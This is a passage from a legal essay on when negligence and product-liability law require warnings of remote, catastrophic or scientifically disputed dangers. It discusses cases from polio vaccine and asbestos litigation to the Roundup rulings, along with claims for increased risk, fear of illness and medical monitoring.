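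Section 10 sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk. If the word refers to probability alone, a one-in-a-million catastrophe would fail the first condition. If it refers to probability and severity together, a catastrophe might easily meet that condition. The word adds more to the test under the first reading, because the fourth condition already weighs the risk against the burden of warning. Section 39, the continuing-risk rule, does not use the word, so a person who lent a car or closed a factory might have to warn of a smaller risk than a manufacturer would. A judge could still reach the same result under either section by asking what a reasonable person would do.

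### Eight billion people and a very small number

Suppose an activity has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Multiplying that chance by the number of people gives 8,000 expected deaths a year. If the chance is one in a billion, there are eight expected deaths a year.

Now suppose that a warning would cost $100,000 and would reduce the probability by a thousandth of its original value, perhaps because a few readers would press for better safeguards. Suppose also that each life is valued at $10 million. If the original probability was one in a million, the warning saves an expected eight lives a year, worth $80 million, and silence is plainly negligent. If it was one in a billion, the warning is worth $80,000, less than it costs, so the test does not require it. The loss and the burden are the same in both cases, so the answer depends entirely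 on which probability is right.

Nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened, because there are no occurrences to count. Courts could use figures in the earlier cases because somebody had counted cricket balls, operations or doses. Even counting can miss a danger. Researchers had tested the polio vaccine on at least 700,000 people before the government licensed it, and nobody then knew of the danger to adults. If a disaster's annual risk has been constant and 200 years have passed without one, standard statistics can rule out only an annual risk above about 1.5 percent. That record can't help a court distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, because 200 safe years are almost equally likely under either.

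Anyone who estimates the probability of the harm must rely on a theory or on expert judgment, as people do when they estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The quality of evidence required for such an estimate is a separate question. Courts also consider probability when a claimant wants to prevent a disaster, and a flood risk of about one percent was central to the German case of *Lliuya v. RWE*.

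If people face the same risk after hearing a warning, the subtraction in the corrected formula gives zero, and the result stays zero however large the catastrophe. Phoebe Lewis lost on appeal partly for this reason. In 2014 a cricket ball hit her in the eye as she walked past a match in Battersea Park, and a trial judge awarded her almost £17,000 because the council had put up no warning. On appeal, Mr Justice Stewart of the High Court pointed out that the players had been in full view and that any reasonable passer-by would assume that grown men were using a hard ball, so a sign would have told her nothing new. He also thought an accident unlikely.

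For a similar reason, Texas courts have been reluctant to require warnings about very rare allergies. People who do not know they have the allergy will assume the warning is meant for others.

A warning about a global disaster can still be useful if it reaches someone who can act. The driver of a stalled car, for example, can call the police instead of running up the road to warn traffic. Similarly, a regulator who learns of a specific fault might order a company to fix it, even though the people in danger could have done nothing themselves. The claimant would then have to show what the regulator would probably have done, and Wisdom's presumption about parents at a clinic does not obviously help with that.

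### Whether to ignore very small probabilities

One argument for ignoring remote risks is that people who tried to guard against all of them could hardly leave the house. Lord Porter called the existence of some risk "an ordinary incident of life", and Lord Radcliffe thought a reasonable cricket club would have done nothing, even if it knew that somebody might one day be hurt.

A catastrophe makes the problem worse, because a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution. At $10 million per life, a warning that costs $100,000 is worth giving if it lowers the annual chance of human extinction by slightly more than one in 800 billion. Almost anyone can imagine a chain of events with about that probability. A company might have to warn both that its product could destroy the world and that withdrawing it could, since the product might have helped to prevent some other disaster. Philosophers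 call it "fanaticism" to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate a decision. Estimates this small are also unreliable, because the chance that the expert has made a mistake is far greater than the chance being estimated.

These are good reasons to distrust the arithmetic, but they do not establish a cut-off. Whether a risk falls below a cut-off depends on the unit used to measure it. One in a million per year is about one in 365 million per day, so a defendant would prefer to state the risk per day. The polio vaccine's risk was below one in a million per dose, but the program covered the whole country. By 1964 a federal committee had reviewed 87 cases of paralysis that followed vaccination and found 57 of them compatible with the vaccine as the cause. A rule that let Wyeth ignore any risk below one in a million would have left all 57 people without a warning. A firm could also avoid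 the duty to warn by dividing a large risk into small enough parts or sharing it with enough other firms.

The English cases offer a more flexible answer. Clerk and Lindsell's textbook on torts, which Stewart quoted in *Lewis*, cautions that *Bolton* does not always make it reasonable to disregard a low likelihood, because severity and the cost of precautions also count. Under *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, a defendant needs a valid reason for ignoring a real risk, but the Privy Council would still let a reasonable person dismiss a danger as "far-fetched". The oil fire counted as a real risk because such fires had happened before, though very rarely. A catastrophe with no precedent would be harder to classify as real or far-fetched.

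The vaccine cases help a claimant here less than their tiny probabilities suggest. If ten million people each take a one-in-a-million risk, about ten will be hurt, and the chance that everyone escapes is roughly one in 22,000. Wyeth could therefore be almost certain that its vaccine would paralyze somebody. A catastrophe with an annual probability of one in a million will most likely never hurt anyone, although its expected death toll is far higher. The oil spill is a closer comparison because it was one event with a remote chance of disaster. But the engineers lost because they could have stopped the spill without expense or disadvantage, which isn't true of a public warning about the end of the world.

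### Too many warnings

Printing a warning usually costs very little. The larger burden is the warning's effect on the people who read it, and B should include both.

In *Reyes*, the American Academy of Pediatrics and a group of state epidemiologists told the Fifth Circuit that warnings at clinics would confuse and frighten people, and would endanger programs that had nearly eliminated polio. Reported cases in the United States had fallen from more than 57,000 in 1952 to 33 in 1970. If a warning about a one-in-a-million risk leads enough parents to refuse the vaccine altogether, it can cause more polio than it prevents.

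Wisdom admitted that some people would refuse the vaccine. But he thought a clinic could, without terrifying anybody, explain the vaccine's small risk alongside the risk of catching polio naturally, and that worried parents could ask for the killed-virus vaccine. When the academy proposed that clinics warn no one, he replied, "That is no answer." He may have been too confident about how people read small numbers, but he was surely right that the possibility of a bad warning does not justify giving none.

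Adding a warning can also distract readers from other warnings. Suppose a label already warns of a one-in-a-thousand danger, and adding a line about a one-in-a-million danger of equal severity makes one reader in a hundred miss the original warning. If readers who see a warning avoid the danger, the new line adds a risk of one in 100,000 and removes a risk of only one in a million. At Battersea Park, the council's chief parks officer testified that visitors paid little attention to signs. The trial judge rejected that as an excuse, and he had a point, because a council that believed it would have no reason to put up any signs.

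This calculation changes when the remote danger is far more severe than the others on the label. Even then, a general warning that a technology might be catastrophic gives most readers nothing to act on, and they may learn to skip the next warning from the same source. A defendant could fairly count that as a drawback of warning. The drawback is much smaller when a company reports a particular fault to the few people who can correct it.

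Wisdom accepted something similar for medicines. A clinic did not have to warn a patient if a doctor had considered that patient's needs and judged the vaccine necessary. The doctor could weigh a risk that the patient might misunderstand. For a danger that threatens everyone, the nearest equivalent to the doctor is probably a government agency, but Wisdom's exception depended on a judgment about one patient. He refused to extend it to public health officials who had decided that vaccination was worth the risk for the population.

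## How well supported the danger must be

The polio vaccine's risk was tiny, but the Surgeon General accepted that it existed and had estimated it. Nobody can estimate the risk from the solvent in the town wells, because the toxicologists cannot agree that it is dangerous at all. If it is harmless, a warning would frighten the town needlessly.

The Hand formula does not distinguish between these two situations. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the solvent causes disease at all, and that if it does, it makes one drinker in a thousand ill. Each drinker's chance of illness is then

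P(illness) = P(solvent is harmful) × P(illness if it is harmful) = 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

In a town of 100,000 people, a well-measured risk of one in 10,000 would make about ten people ill. The solvent will probably make nobody ill, but it has a one in ten chance of making about a hundred people ill. The expected loss is the same in both cases, about ten illnesses.

A careful person might still treat the two risks differently. More counting would barely change a well-measured risk, but one good study could show that the solvent's true figure is zero or one in a thousand, so the factory owner may have a reason to pay for the study. The one-in-ten figure is also only a judgment about the state of the science, and toxicologists on each side would give a different number. Physicists who argued about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth were disagreeing about a figure of this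 kind. In failure-to-warn cases, courts ask what a competent expert could have known at the time and how strong the evidence was, and they have generally not tried to estimate such a figure.

### What an expert could have known

Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, often near people installing or removing asbestos insulation. He sued the manufacturers for asbestosis and other lung disease. The manufacturers wanted to show that even the leading scientists of the time could not have known that asbestos was dangerous in the concentrations their products gave off. Anderson asked the judge to exclude this evidence, arguing that the manufacturers' knowledge was irrelevant because he was relying on strict liability, not negligence.

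In the Supreme Court of California's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), Justice Panelli let the manufacturers present it. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" he asked. A claimant must prove that experts knew of the risk, or could have discovered it, when the maker produced and sold the product. The court measures this by the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" of that period. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that it never read the journals, but nobody can hold it to discoveries that came later. (A later discovery may still create a duty to warn from then on, as it did for Mel when he heard about the brakes.)

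The words "generally recognized and prevailing" seem to favor the defendant when scientists disagree, since a danger that only a minority believes in is not generally recognized. But Panelli's own example is less favorable to defendants. He imagined a manufacturer whose tests contradicted those of others in the scientific community. A reasonably prudent manufacturer might trust its own tests and give no warning, and it might then escape liability for negligence. Under strict liability it has "no such leeway" and must warn of dangers known to the scientific community. Panelli did not say what should happen if the scientific community is split.

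Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the contrast between the two kinds of liability often made little practical difference, because both depend on what the defendant knew or should have known. He is right about dangers that nobody suspected, but the contrast matters more when a company has read the outsiders' results and does not believe them, as is usual in a scientific controversy. The continuing-risk rule is part of negligence law, so someone sued under it could at least argue that they reasonably relied on their own competent tests.

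Five years later Mosk wrote the majority opinion in the Supreme Court of California's *Carlin v. Superior Court (Upjohn Co.)* (1996). Wilma Peggy Carlin said that Halcion, a sleeping pill made by Upjohn, had injured her, and the court applied the *Anderson* rule to the company. Upjohn predicted that drug companies would have to warn of every speculative risk. Mosk replied that the rule did not require this, because a company could defend itself by showing that, when it sold the drug, the suspected link was "too speculative to have been reasonably attributable to the drug" by a scientist doing state-of-the-art research.

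Mosk also listed two reasons for not warning: that the risk is merely "speculative or conjectural", or that it is "so remote and insignificant as to be negligible". The polio vaccine's danger was remote but not speculative, while the solvent's may be speculative but, if it exists, is not especially remote. A defendant who calls an alleged catastrophe "unlikely" may mean either, and a court would need different evidence to test each claim.

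Upjohn also argued that strict liability would discourage research. Mosk thought it might do the opposite, because a company that has to pay for missing a discoverable risk has a reason to look for it. A rule that counted only actual knowledge would reward companies for not looking. But "knowable" does not cover every danger that could ever be found, and under *Anderson* a company is not responsible for failing to make a scientific breakthrough needed to find one.

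### A single report in a medical journal

Michael Finn was born in June 1969 and soon developed severe diarrhea and a spreading rash. A dermatologist diagnosed acrodermatitis enteropathica, a rare and often fatal disease. The only known treatment was a family of drugs that included Diodoquin, made by G. D. Searle. The dermatologist prescribed high doses of Diodoquin, and Finn improved dramatically. In September 1971 his mother noticed that he was having trouble seeing. He is now almost totally blind.

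Finn's lawyers argued that Searle had had enough information to warn doctors. In 1966, two physicians described in *The Lancet* a child with the same disease whose optic nerves had wasted away after long treatment with high doses of Diodoquin. A 1968 report linked similar damage in another patient to Vioform, a related drug, and a third report in April 1971 linked Vioform to a nerve disease that had harmed a few patients' eyes. Searle's experts answered that the original disease might have caused the damage in the first two patients, and that Vioform differed too much from Diodoquin to be evidence of Diodoquin's effects.

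In *Finn v. G. D. Searle & Co* (1984), the Supreme Court of California upheld a jury verdict for Searle. Justice Richardson wrote that evidence of a causal connection can range "from extremely vague to highly certain", and that a single isolated report of a possible link may not require a warning, because passing on every tentative report would weaken the warnings that matter. He added that the strength of the evidence affects what form a warning should take. A company with weak evidence might therefore have to send doctors a cautious note even if it did not yet have to change the label.

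*Finn* is often useful to defendants, but the court decided that the trial judge's instructions had not harmed Finn's case, not that Searle's evidence was too weak. Finn's lawyers had wanted the jury told that Searle must warn of "possible" harmful side effects. The judge deleted the word "possible", and Finn's lawyer replied, "I don't object too much." Another jury might have found for Finn on the same three reports.

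Not long afterward, Searle added a warning that doctors should avoid prolonged high doses of these drugs because patients had reported eye problems. The company said it had relied on the 1966 report, the report about Vioform and nerve disease, Finn's case and a similar case it received two months after his. The two new cases were enough to change Searle's mind about the warning, although it still did not accept that Diodoquin had blinded Finn.

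This way of handling weak evidence depends on more arriving later. A drug company can collect reports and act when more accumulate, although a few more patients will be injured in the meantime. A catastrophe that can happen only once can't produce a series of reports, so the evidence would have to come from theory, experiments or smaller failures of the same kind. *Finn* gives little guidance on how much of that evidence is enough.

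### Ruptures that nobody could explain

Susan Hollis received silicone breast implants in British Columbia in 1983 and later enrolled in a baking course that involved heavy work with her arms. One implant ruptured. The manufacturer, Dow Corning, had told surgeons that "abnormal squeezing or trauma" could conceivably cause a rupture. In 1985 it began warning that an implant could also rupture during normal life, including vigorous exercise.

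In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Hollis v. Dow Corning Corp* (1995), Dow argued that it could not have given the fuller warning in 1983 because it did not know why the ruptures were happening. Justice La Forest rejected the argument, finding no support in Canadian law for Dow's assumption that it had to warn only after reaching firm conclusions about cause and effect. In his view, Dow should have been concerned because nobody could explain the ruptures. Two of the seven judges dissented.

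*Petitioner's Motion for Judicial Notice* (Esfandiari, Alarcon and Wisner, 2022), filed with California's highest court in a later case, includes La Forest's full opinion, which describes how much Dow knew. Surgeons sent the company 78 reports of unexplained ruptures between 1975 and 1984, 48 to 61 of them by late 1983. Dow pointed out that this was fewer than one implant in a thousand. La Forest thought that the severity of a rupture mattered more, and that Dow could easily have mentioned the reports in the leaflet it already packed with each implant. He did not expect a new warning after every rupture, but he agreed with the lower court that it was reasonable to ask for yearly updates.

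The manufacturers in *Hollis* and *Finn* were uncertain about different things, so the decisions are less opposed than they look. Dow knew that its implants had broken inside patients but didn't know why, whereas Searle knew only that patients had gone blind, and not whether its drug had contributed. A manufacturer that knows its own product has failed has a much weaker basis for claiming that there may be no danger. The solvent dispute is closer to *Finn*.

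One part of *Hollis* concerns a disputed danger. In a 1979 paper, Dow's own researchers concluded that material from implants had probably reached patients' lymph nodes and caused inflammation there. La Forest held that Dow should have told surgeons about possible harm from loose gel much sooner, because manufacturers must keep doctors informed of developments "even if they do not consider those developments to be conclusive". Dow's 1985 leaflet shows how a company can do this honestly. In it, Dow mentioned a "limited preliminary study" of infection and gel, explained what would follow if the study was correct, and admitted that the long-term effects of loose gel were unknown.

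### Reasonable evidence on a drug label

Federal regulations on prescription drug labels set a standard between isolated suspicion and proof. Under the version that Mosk quoted in *Carlin*, a company had to add a warning as soon as there was "reasonable evidence of an association of a serious hazard with a drug", even if nobody had proved that the drug caused the harm. The current text, in section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires reasonable evidence of a "causal association". This makes it harder to rely on coincidence, but the cause still does not have to be definitely established.

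Some of the people who take a widely used drug will have heart attacks for unrelated reasons, so a company can learn very little from a list of heart attacks alone. It would learn more if patients on the drug had more heart attacks than similar patients who were not taking it, or if symptoms stopped when patients stopped taking the drug and came back when they resumed. Such evidence can be reasonable well before it is conclusive.

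The regulations also restrict warnings. According to the Supreme Court of California in *Carlin*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not let companies warn of merely theoretical hazards or use a label to describe disagreements among doctors. The court treated the agency's decisions as evidence of what was knowable. It treated them as decisive if a company had fully disclosed the data and the FDA had refused to allow a warning because the data were inconclusive. The company then could not be strictly liable for omitting the warning. A company that had withheld some of the data could not use this defense.

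Labels can describe uncertainty. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), the Supreme Court of California recounted that packages of children's aspirin carried a warning about Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious disease that can follow flu or chicken pox, even before a federal rule required one. The warning said that the cause of the disease was unknown but that some reports claimed aspirin might increase the risk. A parent who read this could choose another painkiller without waiting for scientists to settle the matter. Despite the uncertainty, the warning was useful because it identified a product, a group of patients and a particular illness.

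### The glyphosate dispute

A well-known recent dispute over an uncertain danger concerns glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found sufficient evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in laboratory animals but only limited evidence in people, mainly from studies of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. "Limited" meant that the agency considered a causal link credible but could not rule out chance, bias or some other cause.

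Regulators disagreed. The European Food Safety Authority concluded later in 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also concluded that it was "not likely to cause cancer", as quoted by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, and did not require a cancer warning on the label.

The agencies disagreed partly because they answered different questions. The cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while regulators also consider the doses that people actually receive, which may be harmless. But the agencies also disagreed about the hazard itself, since the European and American regulators doubted that glyphosate was a carcinogen at all. The regulators had also considered unpublished company studies, whereas the cancer agency used only publicly available evidence.

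The regulators' position was also open to criticism. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit set aside the human-health part of an EPA decision on glyphosate because the agency had not adequately supported its conclusion about cancer. The EPA withdrew the decision but stood by its view of the science. A judge asked to identify a single scientific view of glyphosate would have had to choose between official bodies and decide how much to trust the one chosen.

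Juries have reached different verdicts in lawsuits claiming that Monsanto should have warned users that its weedkiller Roundup might cause cancer. In August 2018 a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Courts later cut the award to $20.5 million, but the California Court of Appeal upheld Monsanto's liability for failing to warn. Doctors had diagnosed Johnson's cancer in 2014, a year before the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as probably carcinogenic. His lawyers therefore had to rely on earlier research to show that the risk was knowable. In 2019 another California jury awarded a married couple more than $2 billion, which the judge cut to about $87 million. Monsanto won many other trials.

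These verdicts show that a claimant can win without a scientific consensus, or even the agreement of the main regulator. They are weak evidence about whether glyphosate is dangerous, because each jury heard different experts and decided only whose account was more likely, and Monsanto's conduct toward critical scientists also featured heavily in the trials. Different juries reached different results on much the same science, which makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether it has to warn.

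### How federal law ended most of the warning claims

John Durnell won $1.25 million from a St. Louis jury in 2023 because Roundup carried no cancer warning. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court held that this clause bars a failure-to-warn claim when the EPA has registered a pesticide and approved its label without a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Justice Kavanaugh's opinion treats the EPA's determination as "a federal labeling requirement" that state tort suits cannot change (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026). The Court sent the case back to the Missouri courts (*Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell*, 2026).

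Lower courts had disagreed on the point. According to Dechert (2026), another law firm, the Court signaled that its reasoning also applies to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which are covered by similar federal statutes. In the commentary *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, Ebner (2026) celebrates the ruling as a victory for sound science and expects it to end all pending failure-to-warn suits over Roundup. Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports that the ruling cleared the way for a $7.25 billion settlement of thousands of cases. The holding does not obviously cover a claim that Monsanto should have sold a safer product, because such a claim would not require a new label.

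It is doubtful that the ruling was a victory for science. The Court decided that the EPA's answer controls the label. It did not have to decide whether the answer was right, or whether Monsanto could have known of a danger when Durnell was spraying. If the evidence against a pesticide grows stronger, injured users will apparently have to wait for the EPA to change its mind before they can sue over the label.

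*Durnell* is therefore a poor guide to disputed dangers in general. The defense depends on a federal statute that bars states from imposing different requirements, and on an agency decision under that statute. The owner of the closed factory has neither. Unless some other statute applies, a court would have to decide what the owner had to say, given that the toxicologists disagreed.

### Free speech and disputed warnings

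California had tried to require a glyphosate warning under Proposition 65, a statute that voters approved in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer. California can list a chemical based on a finding by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and it added glyphosate in 2017. Farming groups and Monsanto sued, arguing that the state was forcing them to say something they believed was false.

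In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that California could not require a cancer warning for glyphosate. Under the First Amendment, a government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products with fairly little justification. Other required disclosures need a stronger justification. The majority held that the glyphosate warning was controversial because most of the agencies that had studied the chemical did not think it caused cancer. The warning also failed the stricter test, partly because California could have publicized its views itself instead of requiring sellers to do so.

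California had offered a more careful warning. It stated that the cancer agency considered glyphosate probably carcinogenic, that the EPA considered it unlikely to be, and that the risk depended on exposure. The EPA had said it could approve that wording. Each statement was true, but the majority thought the warning as a whole still told people that glyphosate was dangerous. If an accurate account of a disagreement is too controversial to require, the state has few ways to make a seller mention a danger before nearly everyone accepts that the danger exists.

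The decision does not settle how free speech limits a duty to warn under negligence law. Proposition 65 required certain businesses to display a message in advance, but in a negligence case a jury decides afterward whether silence was reasonable. Defendants can argue that a large damages award puts the same pressure on them to speak. Courts have required warnings about ordinary dangers for generations without treating each one as a constitutional problem, but those dangers were seldom as disputed as the danger from glyphosate.

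The content of the warning probably matters most. Dow could have reported that surgeons had sent it dozens of accounts of unexplained ruptures, which was a fact about its own files. A court following *Bonta* would be much more reluctant to compel a company to say that its product will probably cause a disaster, because that is an opinion about contested science. A person who wants to know about a disputed danger may therefore have a better chance of getting a company's test results than of getting the company to agree that the danger is real.

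### Why regulators can act sooner

Reserve Mining discharged 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior from a plant at Silver Bay, Minnesota. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos, and some reached the drinking water in Duluth. Scientists knew that inhaling asbestos caused cancer, but not whether drinking it did, or whether people in Duluth were swallowing enough to be harmful.

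In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit admitted that it could not call harm more likely than not, or predict that cancer rates would rise. It found only that the fibers the company discharged gave rise to "a reasonable medical concern for the public health". That was enough under a federal statute on pollution "endangering" people's health. Weak evidence of a serious danger justified a remedy, but not the immediate closure of the plant that the trial judge had ordered. The appeals judges ordered the company to stop polluting the lake and gave it a reasonable time to move the waste onto land.

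The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of leaded gasoline in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce lead additives under a provision covering fuels that "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm from gasoline lead, which was difficult because people also took in lead from food, water and paint. The court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that "[a]waiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." He reasoned that danger combines probability and severity, so a smaller risk of a greater harm can be enough.

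A private claimant could not have won damages on this evidence, mainly because regulators and claimants have to prove different things. Congress had told the agencies to prevent danger, so they could act for a whole population before anyone was ill. A claimant must prove that the defendant's conduct probably caused one person's illness, which may be impossible even with perfect science. If a pollutant raises the number of cancers from ten to twelve per 100,000 people, a regulator can say that controlling it would prevent two cancers. But if nothing else distinguishes the twelve patients, the chance that the pollutant caused any one patient's cancer is only two in twelve, or about 17 percent. All twelve would lose if each had to prove that the pollutant probably caused their cancer.

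Courts also review an agency's decision differently from a claimant's case. In *Ethyl*, the judges asked whether the EPA had considered the evidence and reached a rational conclusion, so they did not have to be persuaded themselves that gasoline lead was harmful. That deference makes sense when scientists are still uncertain, because an agency has expert staff and can revise a rule as the evidence improves, while a jury hears one case and cannot reopen its verdict later.

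Regulators still need more than a suspicion. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the Labor Department had not found that existing exposures posed a significant risk. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, did not require scientific certainty and allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions, provided reputable scientific thought supported them. Benzene was known to cause leukemia at high doses, but its effect at low doses was uncertain.

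The difference between regulators and claimants is smaller on whether someone should have warned. A claimant can use an official finding of endangerment to argue that a danger was knowable, and a company that ignored the finding would struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect one. The standards for drug labels and in *Hollis* also allow a duty to warn to arise well before anyone has proved causation, but a claimant who was not warned must still prove causation to recover damages.

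## Claims for increased risk before anyone is hurt

Unlike a regulator, a person suing for damages usually has to be hurt first, even if a warning should have come years earlier. In 2008, Chicago began replacing more than 900 miles of old water mains. About 80 percent of the pipes joining homes to the mains were lead. To help keep lead out of the water, the city added a chemical that coated the inside of those pipes, but construction could shake the coating loose. For five years, the city told residents only that their water might be shut off temporarily. In September 2013, it began telling them to run their taps for three to five minutes after the work to flush out any lead.

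The city replaced Gordon Berry's water meter in 2009. In January 2016, a routine checkup found raised lead levels in the blood of his two-year-old granddaughter, who lived with him. Tests that spring found up to 30.8 parts per billion of lead in his water, about twice the level at which the EPA recommends action. Berry and another resident sued on behalf of everyone living where the city had done such work. They alleged, among other things, that the city had negligently failed to warn them. They asked for a fund to pay for blood tests and for written notice to residents that they might need testing.

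In *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed the negligence claim without deciding whether the city should have warned anyone. The complaint alleged only that the city's work had made lead poisoning more likely, and Illinois law does not treat an increased risk of harm as an injury. Berry's granddaughter had moved out, and he did not allege that anyone still in his household was ill. The request for written notice, in effect a late warning, failed with the rest of the claim.

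Burke cited a comment in the same volume of the Third Restatement that contains the continuing-risk rule. Under that volume, creating a risk can be enough for a duty of care but is not enough for damages.

### Damages for the risk itself

Courts could put a price on risk if they wanted to. Suppose a factory's carelessness gives each of 1,000 neighbors an extra 2 percent chance of a disease that would cost its victim $1 million. A court that treated the risk as an injury could multiply the added probability by the loss:

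damages = p × L = 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

The factory would pay $20 million in total, and about the same if the court waited, because about 20 neighbors would fall ill and recover $1 million each. But paying everyone now gives $20,000 to each of 980 people who will stay healthy, and leaves each of the 20 who fall ill $980,000 short. Waiting gets the money to the people who fall ill, if the factory is still solvent and they can prove what made them ill.

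Illinois courts already do a similar calculation for people who have another injury. In *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), a piece of a catheter had broken off inside a patient and moved to her heart. The Illinois Supreme Court let her recover damages for complications that might never happen, in proportion to their probability. The difficulty of measuring risk therefore can't be the whole reason for refusing people like Berry. Burke's main reason was that almost everything people do creates some risk to others, and tort law exists to compensate those the risk actually harms. She also wanted a workable standard that would keep trivial claims out of court and limit defendants' liability.

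The New Jersey Supreme Court had considered stronger facts in *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987). Pollutants from a town landfill had leaked into the well water of 339 residents, some of whom drank it for up to six years. The court refused to compensate them for an increased risk of disease that nobody had quantified. It relied on a statute that limits claims against public bodies, so the decision did not settle what a private company would owe. In *Mauro v. Raymark* (1989), the same court held that a man exposed to asbestos could recover for a future cancer only if he would probably develop it, so quantifying a small risk would not have been enough.

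English law is just as strict. In *Rothwell v. Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed pleural plaques. These patches of scarring on the lining of the lungs usually cause no symptoms and don't turn into cancer, but they show that a person has inhaled asbestos, which can separately cause fatal diseases. The House of Lords rejected the workers' argument that the plaques, the risk of disease and their anxiety together amounted to an injury, even if none of them did alone. Scotland's parliament reversed the result for Scottish claimants in 2009 by declaring that pleural plaques are an injury.

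In *Palmer v. Teva* (2024), Ontario's Court of Appeal refused to allow a class action over valsartan, a blood pressure drug that manufacturers had recalled because it contained probable carcinogens. The patients sought compensation for their increased risk of cancer and the cost of medical tests, among other losses. The court followed Canada's Supreme Court, which had said in 2020 that negligence law gives people no right to be free from the prospect of harm.

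People whose property is affected may have an easier way to sue. In Georgia, an invasion of property rights is an injury even if the owner cannot prove any actual loss. Healthy townspeople with solvent in their wells might therefore have a claim for the contamination of the wells. Berry made a similar argument under the Illinois constitution, that the city had damaged residents' pipes by making them more dangerous. Burke rejected this because nobody can objectively measure "dangerousness", but she did not rule out a claim where the danger has lowered a property's market value. Such a claim may be some help to the owner of a house beside a machine that could explode, though it would compensate for the fall in price and not for the risk of being killed.

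### Fear of a future illness

Someone who learns of a danger may be frightened immediately, so fear looks more like a present injury than risk does. Courts have still been reluctant to award damages for fear.

Firestone sent toxic waste to a landfill near Salinas, California, in breach of the landfill's rules, and carcinogens reached the neighbors' wells. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that a person with no physical injury can ordinarily recover for a negligently caused fear of cancer only if reliable medical or scientific opinion shows that the cancer is more likely than not to develop. If the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, a serious and reasonable fear is enough. The judges worried that almost everyone is exposed to carcinogens, and that a looser test would leave less money for people who became ill.

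This test is very demanding. If each of 100 neighbors has a 40 percent chance of cancer, about 40 will get it, but none can recover damages for their fear in the meantime. A catastrophe with a one-in-three chance of happening would also fail the test, though most people would find that chance terrifying.

Michael Buckley's risk was much smaller. For three years he worked as a pipefitter for a railroad at New York's Grand Central Terminal, where he breathed asbestos dust for about an hour each working day. His experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at between 1 and 5 percent. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages for his fear unless he developed symptoms of a disease. He had sued under a federal statute for injured railroad workers, which allows some claims for emotional distress after a "physical impact",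 but the Court held that inhaling asbestos did not count as one. The Court also refused him a lump sum for future medical checkups. Schwartz and Appel note in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* (2024) that the Court was concerned that tens of millions of Americans might qualify for such payments, and that many already had health plans that would cover the tests.

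Fear is also an awkward basis for enforcing a duty to warn. People who don't know about a risk don't fear it, so the companies that hid it best would face the fewest claims. A company that gave an honest warning might be sued for the distress the warning caused. Courts could avoid this by basing the claim on the careless exposure rather than the warning, as *Potter* does, but the company would still know that warning people will produce claimants.

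### Paying for medical tests

Medical monitoring has been the most successful of these claims. The claimant asks the defendant to pay for tests that can detect a disease early, and the cost of those tests is smaller and more definite than the value of a risk.

The D.C. Circuit made the classic argument for requiring defendants to pay for medical tests without proof of injury in *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984). The judges imagined a careless motorcyclist who knocks down a pedestrian, who lands on his head. Doctors recommend expensive tests, which show that he is unhurt. The judges thought it obvious that the motorcyclist should pay for the tests, because his carelessness had made them necessary.

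Burke did not accept that a need for tests is a separate injury. She reasoned that the Chicago residents needed tests only because their risk had increased. Her logic is hard to fault, but it seems to apply to Jones as well, and few people would make him pay for his own tests. One possible distinction is that the motorcycle hit Jones, while nothing comparable had happened to most of the residents. They did not even allege that all of them had drunk contaminated water.

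Two groups of cigarette smokers show how little the facts may matter. Both consisted of people aged 50 or over who had smoked the equivalent of a pack of Marlboros a day for at least 20 years and did not have lung cancer. Both wanted Philip Morris to pay for low-dose CT scans, which can find small tumors while they are still treatable. In *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the claim. It required proof of at least "subcellular" changes that substantially increased the risk of disease, which is a form of physical injury, though one that nobody would notice without a laboratory. In *Caronia v. Philip Morris* (2013), New York's highest court refused to recognize an independent claim for monitoring. The judges there thought it would divert money from people who were already sick. (The Massachusetts smokers eventually lost anyway, when a jury found for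 Philip Morris in 2016.)

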